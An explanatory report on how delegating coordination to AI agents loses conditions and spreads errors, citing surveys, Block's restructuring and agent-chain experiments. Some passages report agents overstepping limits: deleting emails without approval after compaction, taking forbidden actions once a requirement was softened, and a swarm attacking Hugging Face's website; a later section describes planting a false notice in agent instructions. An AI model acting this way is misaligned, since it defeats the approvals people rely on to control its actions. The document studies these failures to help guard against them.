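# Risks of delegating organizational coordination to AI agents

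## What coordination is, and what AI agents take over

Coordination means fitting together the work of people or units that depend on one another by settling who does what, when, and on what information. In a manufacturing company, the sales staff know what customers have asked for, the buyers know how long parts take to arrive, and the planners know what the machines can turn out next month. None of them can do their job well without some of what the others know, so they have to share information. In large organizations, they have mostly shared it through managers, who collect it from the people below them, condense it, and pass it up or sideways.

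Companies have begun to give some of this work to AI agents. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools and send messages. A columnist in The Irish Times describes agents as systems that check an invoice, browse the web or send an email unaided. A hand-off is a point where information or work passes from one person or agent to the next, and the relay is the whole chain or network of hand-offs that carries information through an organization. Some companies also run an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results, much as a project manager would.

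A company can use an agent for a single hand-off and keep people at all the others, or it can let agents pass information to one another across the whole business with no person in between.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company makes pumps and sells 1,000 a month. A customer writes that it would want about 4,000 pumps if it wins a tender. The company's sales agent records this as a firm order for 4,000 pumps, four months of normal sales.

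Other agents then act on the record, although the customer has ordered nothing. A forecasting agent raises expected demand, and a purchasing agent orders parts to match. A production agent makes room in the schedule, a finance agent adds the expected revenue, and the executives receive a report that includes a very large sale. Every agent after the first does its job correctly, given the information it received.

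### Why organizations have layers

The usual explanation for layers of management is span of control, the number of people one manager can oversee directly. If every manager oversees *s* people, a workforce of *N* needs about log *N* ÷ log *s* levels of managers above it. A company with 4,096 workers therefore needs four levels with a span of eight, or six with a span of four. A message that follows the chain of command from a worker to the top takes four hand-offs in the first case and six in the second. A message between two workers can take up to eight in the first and twelve in the second, though in practice people take shortcuts. A narrower span gives each manager fewer people to keep track of but slows communication.

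In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, describe the history of organizations as a long attempt to escape this trade-off. They begin with the Roman army, followed by the Prussian General Staff, whose officers planned and processed information while others fought, and then the New York and Erie Railroad. In the 1850s, when trains were colliding on the railroad's line of more than 500 miles, Daniel McCallum drew what Dorsey and Botha call the first organizational chart.

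This history comes from advocates, and their limit of three to eight people per leader is less firm than they suggest. In their own Roman figures, a centurion had ten tent groups under him and a legion had ten cohorts. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Meta's AI team has fifty employees to one manager. The existence of some limit seems hard to dispute, but it presumably depends on how much each employee needs from the manager.

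### What a manager does besides carrying the message

Dorsey and Botha describe a manager's job as knowing what is happening across the team and relaying that context up and down. Put a human sales manager at the pump company's first hand-off, though, and she does a good deal more than relay:

- She filters. Most customer messages do not concern the factory, and she passes on the few that do.
- She checks. "Would want, if" is odd wording for the biggest order of the year, and one phone call settles what the customer meant.
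- She translates. What the sales team would call a strong prospect, the production planner needs to hear as "nothing to build yet."
- She resolves conflicts. When purchasing wants less stock and production wants more, she and her colleagues settle it or take it to someone who can.
- She can refuse. She can decline to enter the order until the customer signs something, even if her own boss would like the number in this quarter.
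- She answers for it. If the order turns out not to exist, someone will ask her why she recorded it.

Agents can take over a fair part of this list. Language models are already used every day to filter text and reword it for a different reader, and a company can program some of the checks, for example by making the sales agent look for a signed purchase order. Refusal is harder to hand over, because the company has to give the agent both grounds and permission to hold something back. Accountability stays with people by definition, since it is the duty of an identified person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a Wharton survey in which managers split almost evenly on whether the employee using the agent, that employee's manager or the risk team is accountable.

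Human managers also do the tasks on this list badly, often enough that they aren't a safe baseline. A sales manager with a quarterly target has a reason to read "if we win" optimistically. When she condenses a message, she may pass on the conclusion without the doubts behind it, which March and Simon named uncertainty absorption in 1958. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, points out in his newsletter One Useful Thing that information in organizations is scattered among people who are often reluctant to share it or forget to. He also describes a minor incident that contrasts with the pump example. He had given the wrong project number in an email to his town about a permit, and one of his agents noticed, told him, and drafted a correction. He is not entirely sure how it spotted the error.

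So relaying information through people has drawbacks that a fair comparison must include. But managers also learn how the business works by passing its information along, and this benefit is easy to overlook.

### Three degrees of delegation

At the lowest degree of delegation, the agent drafts an order entry or a forecast, and a person decides what to do with it. At the next degree, the agent does the work but waits for a person's approval before anything takes effect. At the highest degree, the agent acts alone, and people monitor the results or check a sample of them.

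At the pump company, a sales agent that only drafts would suggest "firm order, 4,000" to a clerk who has the customer's message open. An agent that needs approval would fill in the order form and wait for the clerk to accept it. An agent acting alone would send the record straight to forecasting. If people then checked one record in twenty at random, there would be a 95 percent chance that nobody read the false order at the first hand-off.

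The best recent figures on how companies divide among these degrees come from *The Adaptive Advantage*, a study that the Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective published on October 13, 2026. According to a secondhand report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, 35 percent of the managers surveyed use AI for suggestions or drafts, 48 percent let it do the work subject to approval, and 17 percent let it operate autonomously with monitoring or sample checks. *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), by Wharton and GBK Collective, confirms the 17 percent figure. It also reports that the survey covered 1,416 leaders and employees of US enterprises, that 67 percent use agents to complete tasks or run workflows, and that 28 percent say AI is fully embedded in core processes.

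These figures are shares of managers, and we can infer little from them about shares of hand-offs. A manager who insists on approving every refund may let an agent write the weekly status summary unreviewed, and may still describe the arrangement as one with approval.

The same problem makes a PYMNTS survey less reassuring than it looks. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm, 90 percent of retailers and 85 percent of construction firms limit agents to look-up access, which lets them retrieve information but not carry out any action. An agent under that rule could not order parts for 4,000 pumps, but it could tell the head of purchasing that a firm order for 4,000 pumps exists, and she would order the parts herself. Limits on action do not stop an agent from relaying information, which is most of what matters for coordination.

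Still, the degree of delegation greatly affects how far an error gets before anyone can stop it. Leeron Walter, a vice president at the employee-monitoring company Teramind, described a large US retailer where an employee had set up AI to automate customer emails. According to Entrepreneur, a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Walter works for a company that sells monitoring and did not name the retailer, so the story is more an illustration than evidence. A drafting tool with the same faulty instructions would have produced a bad draft that an employee could have read before sending.

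### How common agents are

In McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*), 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22 percent. The share of respondents who credit AI with any effect on operating profit was also unchanged, at 37 percent.

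The qualifier "in at least one function" matters because few respondents are scaling agents in any given department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks the same survey down by department. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. IT has the highest share of respondents scaling agents, at 12 percent, followed by knowledge management at 11 percent. The shares are lower for the departments in the pump example, at 8 percent for marketing and sales, 5 percent for supply chain or inventory management, 5 percent for strategy and corporate finance, and 3 percent for manufacturing. At most 3 percent of respondents could therefore be scaling agents in all four, so the full chain in the example must be rare.

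Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), a survey of more than 500 US business and IT leaders, provides the closest thing to a direct count of agents working with other agents across departments. Fifteen percent said their organizations had scaled orchestrated, cross-functional use of several agents. That is more than McKinsey's departmental figures might suggest, but Deloitte surveyed a different population, and "cross-functional" use need not include a factory. Only 5 percent called their business processes highly prepared for agents, but 61 percent expect most agents in use to be generally autonomous within four years, with humans in an oversight role.

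One executive told a columnist for The Irish Times that the company's agents were doing well at forecasting demand for thousands of products and monitoring stock. The people who used to do those jobs were still employed, for now. The more advanced companies seem to be at a similar stage, with agents relaying information and the people who used to relay it still on staff.

### The case for giving the relay to machines

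Dorsey and Botha want to go much further. They published their essay on March 31, 2026, about a month after Block laid off some 4,000 employees, roughly 40 percent of its staff. They argue that hierarchy exists to move information, which only people could do until now, and that AI can take over that function. By their account, companies that had tried to do without managers lacked such a substitute. Zappos lost many employees, Spotify drifted back toward conventional management as it grew, and Valve's flat structure proved hard to extend beyond a few hundred people.

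They propose a "company world model", a continuously updated picture of what people are building, what is blocked, where resources are going and what is working. Block is remote-first, so its decisions, discussions, designs, code and plans already exist as machine-readable records. Employees who need context would get it from the model instead of waiting for managers to pass it down. A second model would represent customers, using transactions that Block sees from both sides, through Cash App for buyers and Square for sellers. An "intelligence layer" on top of both models would assemble products for particular customers. In their example, the system offers a short-term loan with an adjusted repayment schedule to a restaurant heading into a slow season. It does this before the owner looks for a loan, and without a product manager deciding to build the offer.

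Dorsey and Botha leave three roles for people and see no need for a permanent middle layer. Individual contributors are specialists who build and run parts of the system. Directly responsible individuals own a problem that cuts across teams and can pull in resources from other teams to solve it. One of them might, for instance, spend 90 days on the loss of merchants in one market segment. Player-coaches do technical work themselves and help the people around them develop.

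The case is stronger than news of the layoffs alone may suggest. In the company of 4,096 workers, information that follows the chain of command goes through up to eight hand-offs, and at each one somebody can delay it, forget it or shade it in their own favor. With a shared model there are only two hand-offs, one into the model and one out. If both work well, the model should lose less information than the human chain and deliver it days sooner.

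Dorsey and Botha also leave some decisions to people: ethical questions, novel situations, and high-stakes moments where a mistake could end the company. They grant that people pick up things the model cannot, such as trust and the feeling in a room. They do not explain how anyone finds out that a case belongs on this list. In the pump company, nothing looked novel. The sales agent produced an ordinary order record with a customer, a product and a quantity, and a person would have had to open the original message to see that there was a decision to make.

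It is also unclear who checks the records that go into the model. Dorsey and Botha assign strategy and priorities to the directly responsible individuals, people and craft to the player-coaches, and alignment to the model. None of these roles includes questioning a record before it enters the model, or refusing to enter it. Perhaps individual contributors would do this as part of running their systems. How much Dorsey and Botha can safely promise depends a lot on who does this checking, and they expect that parts of the new structure "will likely break before they work."

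### Block's results to November 2026

Block finished its restructuring in the second quarter of 2026, at a cost of $495 million in charges, the Observer reports. *Block Shares Jump on ASX After Third-Quarter Beat*, in International Business Times Australia, reports that third-quarter revenue rose nearly 10 percent from a year earlier to $6.72 billion, and gross profit rose 22 percent to $3.24 billion. Adjusted operating income nearly doubled to $923 million. Unadjusted operating income rose 5 percent to $428 million, after $435 million in contingencies, restructuring and other charges. Product development spending fell 11 percent.

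The case shows at least that a company can cut two-fifths of its staff, many of whom presumably relayed information, and keep growing for two quarters. It is harder to credit the new structure with the growth. Munis reports that gross profit was already rising 24 percent in the last quarter before the layoffs, so the pace has barely changed. Consumers were also spending freely, according to CNA's *Block lifts profit outlook on Cash App strength, reaches preliminary DOJ settlement* (2026).

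The unfavorable figures are also inconclusive. Losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables rose 66 percent to $602 million, while consumer lending grew 40 percent. Worse lending decisions or a deliberate move into riskier loans could explain the gap. Block also reached a preliminary settlement with the US Department of Justice, at an expected net cost of about $764 million, over a charge that it had failed to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. CNA's account does not connect the charge to AI.

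Block is turning its internal tools into products. In July it released Buzz, a workspace that people and agents share. On November 10, less than a week after a reported second round of layoffs, it introduced Builderlab, a managed platform built on Buzz. In early reactions to Buzz, some developers complained that it is full of bugs, while one user was glad to have one workspace instead of seven browser tabs. Block expects its first revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Block's finance and operating chief, Amrita Ahuja, who expects companies to list agents on their organizational charts. She thinks that agents, like employees, need context, information and an understanding of goals that may change.

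None of these results measures errors in relaying information. To measure them, Block would have to count how often its world model contains a false statement, how many decisions rest on one, and how long it takes somebody to notice. A growing company can absorb many such errors without a visible effect on gross profit. Hardly any company seems to have kept such a count for its human managers, so even a good figure for the machines would have little to be compared with. Interest in measuring errors is moderate. Business Today's *AI budgets are rising, but costs are becoming a bigger problem* reports that in the Wharton study, 37 percent of managers whose departments measure returns on AI track reductions in error rates, slightly fewer than track hours saved.

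### Agents that organize themselves

Dorsey and Botha assume that people will design the new structure. Mollick did too until recently. He had expected companies to need years of careful work, much like building a firm, to make groups of agents effective, but in One Useful Thing in October 2026 he writes that he now believes he was wrong. He calls this a case of the "Bitter Lesson," the repeated finding in AI research that better learning systems and more computing power outperform elaborate rules written by people.

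Mollick's main evidence is OpenAI's announcement in September of a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The proof had not been formally accepted when he wrote. OpenAI gave groups of agents different problems, shifted the effort to Navier–Stokes when they made progress, and had its Codex system carry the best ideas between groups. Thousands of agents did the rest of the organizing themselves, exchanging about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. On a smaller scale, Mollick asked Codex for ideas for his next post, and it started three agents. When he described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen.

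His explanation is that much of management exists because people's goals differ from their employer's (economists call this the principal-agent problem) and because communication between people takes a lot of time and effort. Agents do not compete for promotion or protect their own authority. If he is right, an orchestrator needs far less human design than most companies assume, and delegating a relay takes less work.

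Mathematics is an easier case, though, because other mathematicians or a proof-checking program can check a proof line by line. A swarm can therefore have many bad ideas along the way and still succeed. The pump company can't check a sales forecast this way. It may have no hard evidence until it learns the result of the tender, when the parts are already in the warehouse. Mollick says he does not know how self-organizing agents handle the long, unglamorous work that fills most of an organization's time.

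Mollick also discusses a darker case from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents organized itself in ways nobody had planned and attacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The swarm worked well by the usual standards of management, because the agents did not leave the effort to others and some gave up their own scores for the group. He thinks the principal-agent problem has moved and now lies between the swarm and the people it is supposed to work for. The pump company has a more ordinary problem. Its agents cooperate smoothly and have no goals that conflict with the company's, but none of them goes back to read the customer's message.

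## Loss of information when messages are summarized and passed on

March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958; 2nd ed. 1993) uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for passing on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it. The recipient can no longer judge how good the evidence was. Some of this loss is intended, since summaries spare executives from having to read every customer email.

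Uncertainty absorption differs from a false statement. In the pump example, the sales agent wrote "firm order," which was false, and anyone who compared the record with the customer's message would have seen it. But the company could also have filled its warehouse without a single false sentence:

- Customer to sales agent: "If we win the tender, we would want about 4,000 pumps."
- Sales agent to forecasting agent: "Customer is bidding for a tender and would want about 4,000 pumps for it."
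- Forecasting agent to purchasing agent: "Tender customer's requirement: about 4,000 pumps."
- Purchasing agent to production agent: "Parts for 4,000 pumps are on order for the tender customer."
- Production agent to finance agent: "We have reserved capacity for 4,000 pumps for the tender customer."
- Finance agent to executives: "The production plan includes 4,000 pumps for one customer, four months of normal sales."

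The sales agent drops the word "if" when it hands off the message, though a careful reader could still infer the condition from "bidding." After that, the only sign of it is the word "tender." The last three messages are true because the agents have ordered the parts, which looks to an executive like evidence of a sale.

Suppose the customer has a one-in-four chance of winning. Expected demand is then 0.25 × 4,000 = 1,000 pumps, but that figure would also mislead a planner, because the customer will buy either 4,000 or none. The planner needs to decide how much to pay now to be able to deliver quickly later. A planner who reads only "requirement: about 4,000 pumps" has no reason to think there is such a decision to make.

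Standard forms make this loss of information worse. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent undecided between two readings of a message can produce exactly the same record as an agent sure of one. Because the record is complete and well formed, the next agent trusts it more than it should, an effect they call confidence laundering.

### Experiments with chains of language models

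To study how messages change as they are passed on, researchers have each model in a chain rewrite the previous model's text, as in the game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) borrowed this design from research on human culture and showed that biases too small to matter in one text can build up along a chain. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) used repeated translation and found more distortion in longer chains, and often in those that mixed more languages or models.

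In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed an invented 195-word news story about library renovations through a chain of 100 steps on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text and an instruction to share the important parts. The researchers marked 26 details in the story and ran the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 details remained at the end, in a text of about 50 words, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived and quantities held up well, but hedged statements had a half-life of one step.

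No company passes a message through 100 agents, and an instruction to share "the important parts" encourages cuts. The half-life is the more worrying result because it concerns the first hand-off. Details like "4,000 pumps" lasted in these chains, but conditions like "if we win" did not. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) also lists exceptions and edge cases among the first things lost in compression, although it includes specific numbers too.

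In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten had moved close to 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and the gap between the extremes had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. The cautious texts became more confident and the overconfident ones less so. A chain like this would make a customer's tentative answer sound firmer and a salesman's exaggerated claim sound weaker, so the reader could no longer tell from the wording how strong the evidence was. People who read relayed texts rated them as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

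Summarizing a message even once can remove a qualification. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. In 26 to 73 percent of cases, summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B stated broader conclusions than the originals supported. Most models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse. All ten models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

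Agents also edit documents that they pass along. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields and then undo the edits, for example by splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. A perfect model would return the original document. After 20 edits, the best models of early 2026 had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1 and GPT-5.4 71.5. Basic tools for reading files and running code did not help the four models tested with them.

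Most edits were close to perfect, but occasionally one lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more. These large failures accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss, so someone who spot-checks a few edits could easily miss them. But the models are improving fast. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 14.7 on the same test, and GPT-5.4 came out only 16 months after the version tested.

### When the task survives and the condition does not

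An agent that works for hours also relies on summaries of its own earlier work. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the software replaces the history with a summary, which engineers call compaction.

Losing information through summarization often does little harm. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports no meaningful change in task performance for two models with very large context windows, whether their history was compacted (summarized) early or late. Saving the full history to a file the agent could consult did not consistently improve performance either. This is good evidence that summaries do not generally ruin an agent's work. However, an agent can finish a task and still break a condition that someone attached to the task.

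Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until they said so. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. After compaction, when told to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. In wider tests, mostly on smaller models, summaries kept only 17 percent of such conditions on average.

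A condition can also stay in the message but stop having any effect. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents fictional office tasks with an unmet requirement, such as security approval for sending a document outside the company. A reviewing agent identified the requirement every time. A second agent wrote the hand-off message, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. When the message kept the requirement unchanged, the third agent never took the forbidden action.

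When the second agent summarized over several simulated steps, 97.2 percent of hand-offs no longer presented the requirement as binding, and the third agent took the forbidden action in 31.9 percent. When the hand-off left the unresolved approval to someone later in the chain, the figures were 76.7 and 60.8 percent. In one example, the hand-off mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality. The third agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

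Results varied a lot between models. Across all conditions, the third agent took the forbidden action in 58.3 percent of cases with one DeepSeek configuration and in none with GPT-5.4-mini.

### Summaries of summaries

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports the best test on newer models. Liu built 56 small text puzzles with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. 300 characters is enough to state all the rules of any of the puzzles, so the limit alone does not explain a failure.

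All six models learned less in the chain than when a single agent worked alone. For four of them, including the two strongest, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four rounds. The improvement from experience was 19 percent smaller in the chain for GPT-6 Astra, 26 percent smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 30 to 48 percent smaller for the weaker models.

Liu then looked for the cause, using the ten puzzles where each model lost most. On these, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.24 out of 5 alone and 1.65 in the chain, a loss of 2.59 points, which Liu split into three parts:

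- Changing the agent cost nothing (−0.05 points). A new agent with the full record of earlier rounds did as well as the one that had played them.
- Fitting the full record into 300 characters cost 0.82 points.
- Writing each note from the previous note, without the full record, cost 1.82 points, or 70 percent of the loss.

Better instructions made little difference when Liu told GPT-6.1 Sol to list what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open. It scored 1.57, slightly below the ordinary note. Longer notes helped more, because they had room for observations that the writer could not yet explain. Across all the puzzles, a fact that was correct in one GPT-6.1 Sol note was also correct in the next 89 percent of the time. A missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 percent of the time, even though each agent played a fresh round and could have found it.

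These agents had to work out the rules for themselves, whereas the pump customer stated the "if" in plain words. The experiment more closely resembles a slower loss of information. Suppose the customer announces a big tender every year and has never won one. Each year's agent sees a single tender, finds nothing odd about it, and leaves it out of its note. Only someone who reads the old messages would then see the pattern. Liu does not claim that losses in real work would be as large as in the puzzles.

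### Are people better at this?

People lose the same kinds of information when they pass messages on. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite a long line of studies in which human retelling simplifies a story, gradually removes expressed doubt and separates claims from their sources. Rank makes these losses worse. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that how people express uncertainty depends on social hierarchy as well as on how likely something is. People are also reluctant to deliver bad news, which psychologists call the MUM effect.

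Human chains can also work well. Liu modeled the puzzle experiment on a 2021 study by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives and left a message for the next player, and the chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. This doesn't prove that people relay information better than agents, because the starting situation in Liu's puzzles changed every round and the puzzles often took several rounds to work out. No study seems to have tested people and current models on the same chain task.

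Mollick observes that agents do not compete for promotion, which removes one motive for softening bad news, but pressure can still distort what they pass on. Sun and colleagues put some common office pressures into the text that the agents worked from. The requirement lost its force in 34.2 percent of hand-offs written under a deadline, 65.3 percent of those that fitted it into an existing plan, and 76.4 percent of those that followed repeated assurances that the risk was low. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to favor a user's beliefs over the evidence.

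The researchers supplied the pressure themselves, so these rates do not measure how often it would arise in a real company. But deadlines and reassurances are common in business email, and an agent that reads "the board is counting on this quarter" may soften its report much as a sales manager with a quarterly target would. The manager's colleagues have had years to learn how much to discount her optimism, and they have less experience with the agent's.

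A better argument for agents is that they can read the complete record. In Liu's experiment, a newcomer with that record lost nothing compared with the agent that had been there all along. No new manager could read eight predecessors' correspondence before her first meeting. This supports the shared company model that Dorsey and Botha propose, provided the model keeps the original messages and not just summaries.

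### Passing on the source, the confidence and the conditions

The obvious remedy is to send more than the conclusion. Sun and colleagues describe a requirement in four parts: an instruction to stop, the condition that must come true first, the person who can settle it, and what to do in the meantime. For the pumps, a message with all four might read:

"Do not order parts or reserve capacity. The customer would want about 4,000 pumps if it wins a tender, and the result is not out. The sales manager will confirm. Until then, only ask suppliers for prices and delivery times."

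When Sun and colleagues added all four parts to 64 hand-offs, most of them damaged, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent to zero. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop lowered the rate from 81.2 percent to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left it at 73.4 percent. So "the tender is undecided" would protect the company much less than "do not order parts." Part of this result follows from the setup, since the researchers had told the acting agent to obey explicit stops and treat caveats as non-binding. Companies may well give their agents similar instructions, though.

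Storing conditions separately also helps. Wang and colleagues built a tool that collects conditions and attaches them to each new summary, and more than 90 percent survived. However, the agent that reads the reminder may still not follow it. In their email experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13, which is still more than most people would accept.

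A company can instead make the receiving agent check for permission before it acts. In Sun and colleagues' test, this cut forbidden actions to 1.6 percent but did not correct the faulty hand-offs. A purchasing agent that requires a signed order would buy no parts without one, but executives could still read a faulty report of a very large sale.

A confidence level also helps, up to a point. In Shi and colleagues' tests, agents using every model tried were less overconfident about a result when they received a signal of uncertainty with it. But the source of the doubt is lost when it is reduced to a single number. From "25 percent" alone, the purchasing agent cannot tell whether to call the customer, wait for the tender or look for a missing document. Shi and colleagues would rather pass along part of the sending model's internal state, which might carry more of that information to another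 model but would be unreadable to managers.

Knowing the source of an answer matters most when something went wrong in finding it. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compares single agents that search the web with orchestrators that delegate the search to other agents. When a website refused access, single agents answered about 73 percent of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52 to 54 percent with delegation. The orchestrator received only the final response and had no way to detect that a source had failed. The paper presents this as a possible but unproven explanation for the gap.

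*KVMem* (2026) points out that a longer summary lowers the risk of losing information but uses more of the context window, and that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Models also reason less well as their input grows, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), so sending everything to every agent would cause other errors.

Liu gives the full record to the agent that writes the note and only the note to the agent that reads it. With 300-character notes, as before, this recovered 70 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss and 82 percent of GPT-6 Astra's on the hardest-hit puzzles. But the writers have much more to read. In a chain of eight hand-offs, they read 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 rounds of records in total, instead of eight rounds and the notes. For *n* hand-offs, the total is *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2, so it grows roughly with the square of the chain's length.

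Including the conditions in a summary adds little reading time for people, but reading the sources adds much more. The pump message above has about 40 words. An executive who receives 40 messages of that length in a week and reads 240 words a minute needs about seven minutes for them, compared with under two minutes for ten-word summaries. Reading a 300-word original for each would take another 50 minutes. The practical compromise is to write out the conditions and link to the source, which she will rarely open.

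The four-part message protects a condition only if someone has noticed it. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the reviewing agent had always identified the requirement before the hand-off began. If the pump company's sales agent misreads the customer's email as a firm order, it will have no reason to write "do not order parts," and the "if" will appear only in the original email.

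## How one agent's error spreads to others

The false order in the pump company's sales records does no harm until another agent uses it. An agent adopts a false claim when it takes the claim from its input and uses it as a premise. The forecasting agent adopts the false order when it raises expected demand, even if its forecast never includes the number 4,000. An agent that wrote "the sales record lists 4,000 pumps, but the customer's email does not support this" would have repeated the claim without adopting it.

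Error propagation is the spread of one error as one agent after another adopts it. Amplification means the error affects more agents, or distorts their work more, than it did at the start. Attenuation is the opposite. Correction is narrower than attenuation because it requires an agent to replace the false claim with the true one. If the finance agent leaves the parts order out of its report to save space, the error is attenuated but not corrected, and the parts are still on their way.

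Five agents could produce five wrong records without propagation if each misread a different email. The company would then have five mistakes to fix, but some would probably show up as contradictions. If the sales agent recorded 4,000 pumps and the purchasing agent, working separately from the same email, ordered parts for 400, someone might notice the mismatch. After one error propagates, all the records agree, so there is no mismatch to notice. The company has only one mistake to find, but it must also undo everything that other agents built on it.

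### The arithmetic of a chain

As a hypothetical example, suppose each of five hand-offs has a 1 percent chance of introducing an error into an item, and nobody catches the errors. The probability that an item has no errors is 0.99⁵ = 0.951, so 4.9 percent of items contain at least one. A company that handles 200 items a day would have about 10 faulty items.

Suppose an error enters at the first hand-off, and an agent at each of four later hand-offs could catch it. If each agent catches 30 percent of the errors that reach it, the error has a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴) of surviving all four, compared with 81 percent (0.95⁴) if each catches only 5 percent.

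Combining the two calculations gives the share of items that end up wrong. An error from the first hand-off goes through four checks, one from the second goes through three, and one from the last goes through none. If each check catches 30 percent of errors, the share is about 0.01 × (0.7⁴ + 0.7³ + 0.7² + 0.7 + 1) = 2.8 percent, or between five and six items a day. If each catches 5 percent, it is 4.5 percent, or nine a day. Even fairly good checks remove less than half of the daily errors, because errors made late in the chain go through few of them.

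All of this assumes that whether one agent errs or misses an error has no bearing on whether the next one does, which is often unrealistic. If all four later agents only check whether the order form is complete, an error that passes the first will pass the rest. Four checks that each catch 30 percent of errors then catch no more than a single check would, and 70 percent of first-step errors survive instead of 24 percent. Real chains presumably fall somewhere between these two figures, and closer to 70 percent when the agents share a model, data or instructions.

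### Adoption and false consensus

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model adoption much as epidemiologists model infection. They treat a workflow as a network, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second reads the first one's output, and follow one false claim through it in rounds:

1. Each agent has an adoption probability *s*, the chance that it currently relies on the claim.
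2. In each round, every upstream agent that has adopted the claim gets one chance to pass it on, and succeeds with probability *β*.
3. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability *δ*, for example because it checks a source or forgets.
4. The agent's new adoption probability is (1 − *δ*)*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*, where *f* is the chance that at least one upstream agent succeeds.

Suppose the purchasing agent reads messages from the sales agent and the forecasting agent, which have both adopted the false order. Take *β* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.1, again invented. Then *f* = 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the purchasing agent has a 51 percent chance of having adopted the order after one round, up from 30 percent with the sales agent alone. After two rounds the chance is 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.51, or 71 percent, and it eventually levels off at *f* ÷ (*f* + *δ*), or 84 percent.

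The forecasting agent knows only what the sales agent recorded about the order. In the model, its message still raises the chance that a reader adopts the claim by as much as a separate confirmation would. This seems realistic for a reader who doesn't check where a claim came from.

Error coverage is the average adoption probability across all agents. If four of the pump company's five agents rely on the false order, coverage is 80 percent. False consensus occurs when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. The agents may not have discussed the order, so "consensus" means only that they share a premise.

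Xie and colleagues also derive a rule that a small error will grow when *β* × *ρ* is larger than *δ*. The spectral radius, *ρ*, measures how strongly the agents feed information back to one another. It is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 2 for a central agent exchanging messages with four workers. In a one-way chain nothing comes back, so *ρ* is 0 and the rule predicts that errors fade. Yet coverage in such a chain reached 92 percent in the researchers' own test. They offer the rule as a rough aid to analysis, and it looks unsuited to one-way chains, the simplest kind of relay.

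The tests used to set the model's parameters also measured whether agents copied text rather than whether they adopted a claim. Each test used five agents and a random codeword, and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword. The model closely matched the infection curves from these tests. It matched logs of real planted falsehoods less well, and was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

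### Planting a false claim

Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data migration in one agent's instructions. They tested six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents, with three or four agents per team. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, an average of 89 percent of agents had adopted it. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

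How far the error spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two frameworks with an orchestrator, a false notice planted in the orchestrator spread to every agent. When the notice was planted in a worker, it spread to only 16 percent of agents in one framework and 10 percent in the other.

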